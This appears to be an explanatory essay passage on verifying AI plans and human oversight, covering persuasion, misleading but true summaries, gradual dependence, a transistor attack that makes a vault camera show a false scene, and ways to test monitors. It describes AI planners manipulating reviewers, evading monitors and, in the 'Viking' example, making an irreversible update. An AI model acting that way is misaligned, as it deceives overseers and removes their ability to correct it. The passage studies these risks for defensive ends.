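Engineers still have to limit the set of operator behaviours. If operators may do anything, one of them could carry the diamond out of the vault, and every plan would fail, including doing nothing. Engineers could exclude such behaviour when it is unrelated to the plan, or count only harm that the plan makes more likely.

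The safest model also includes an operator who may approve anything, so the verifier has to show that the plan is safe even if the operator approves carelessly. The planner then gains nothing by persuading the operator, but asking for approval doesn't strengthen the safety guarantee.

### Persuasion and gradual dependence

A model can represent a covered camera with a single yes-or-no variable, which anyone can check by looking at the lens. Persuasion can't be represented this way, because an AI that explains its plan is supposed to change what people believe, and helpful and manipulative explanations may both raise the approval rate. An explanation can also mislead using only true statements if it leaves out the important ones.

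Approval rates are a poor measure of persuasion. Suppose 20% of proposed plans are bad, and reviewers approve 80% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. The AI then starts writing more appealing summaries, and reviewers approve 95% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones. The overall approval rate rises from 66% to 88%, which might look like better plans or better explanations, but the share of approved plans that are bad rises from 3% to almost 14%.

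Operators can test whether the AI's summaries mislead reviewers by slipping known bad plans into the queue, having the same AI summarise them, and counting how many the reviewers approve. They can test sensors the same way, by creating a known fault and checking whether the sensors detect it. Both tests work only for faults that the testers can create and recognise.

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to clear questions about physical facts, such as whether the camera shows what is happening in the room. Whether an argument has manipulated somebody is rarely that clear, so even a perfect solution to their problem might not cover persuasion.

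Gradual dependence is also hard to detect because each plan adds only a little to it. Suppose operators recheck half of an AI's recommendations by hand, and each trouble-free week lowers that share by 2% of its current value. After a year, they recheck about 17%. No weekly plan lowers the share by more than one percentage point, so a test that compares each plan with doing nothing that week would probably pass them all. The plans may also be good. The operators check less because the AI keeps being right, and they lose the practice they would need if it were wrong.

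Roger and colleagues expect that overseers can use only the short-term consequences of an AI's actions, probably those that appear within a week. Dependence on the AI usually takes longer to appear, and may not show until an emergency. A drill without the AI can reveal it sooner, especially if operators compare the results with those from before they started using the system.

A model of people can also go out of date because people change their behavior in response to the system it helps to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million safe miles. That record may be weak evidence of the car's future safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A simulation based on drivers' earlier behavior would not show this change.

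### Can people judge a plan by inspecting it?

In 2022, AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can't inspect an advanced AI's output and tell whether its consequences will be good. Those consequences depend on a large world that nobody fully understands, and an AI more capable than its overseers can use options they would never consider.

The transistor attack on the vault's camera is an example. An auditor who doesn't know about the property of transistors it exploits could read every command and find nothing wrong. A simulation is better than reading, because it can follow interactions that no auditor could trace by hand. But if the auditor's colleagues built the simulation and don't know about the property either, it will show a working camera. The simulation then lacks a correct causal path from the plan to the oversight variable, which is the second condition for detecting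 an oversight effect, and nothing reveals the error.

One reply to this objection is to limit the planner's domain. A planner that can only set the output of power stations has far fewer ways to surprise people than one that can send emails and write software. Roger and colleagues give the example of AIs operating a power plant, where the worst failures are concrete and soon visible, such as secretly buying electricity instead of generating it, or hacking the meters. They contrast this with research on AI alignment, where people may be unable to recognise good work until there is a complete solution. The objection remains strong for tasks like alignment research.

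People can also approve only short plans and compare each prediction with the result before approving the next step. This works as long as each step leaves them able to see the result and change course, and the shorter the plans, the more safety depends on this. Viking's last battery update was a single step, and it left people unable to correct it.

Another reply is that people can reject a plan at any suspicious sign, so they don't have to predict everything it will do. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their reporter. If an honest reporter indicates that the video doesn't show what is happening in the room, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. This makes the task easier than the one Yudkowsky describes, but it depends on having an honest reporter.

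Rejecting more plans means giving up some useful ones. Christiano and colleagues worry that searching for plans nobody can understand might be very effective, which would give people a strong incentive to do it. Part of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how useful the remaining plans would be. A strict check might make an AI safe enough to run a power plant but also reject every plan that would make a more capable AI worth building.

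Operators also need a better rule than rejecting plans that look strange, because the transistor attack can look ordinary. They could approve only combinations of commands that engineers have already tried on real equipment under similar conditions. This rule would block an attack that needs a new combination, even if nobody knew why that combination was dangerous.
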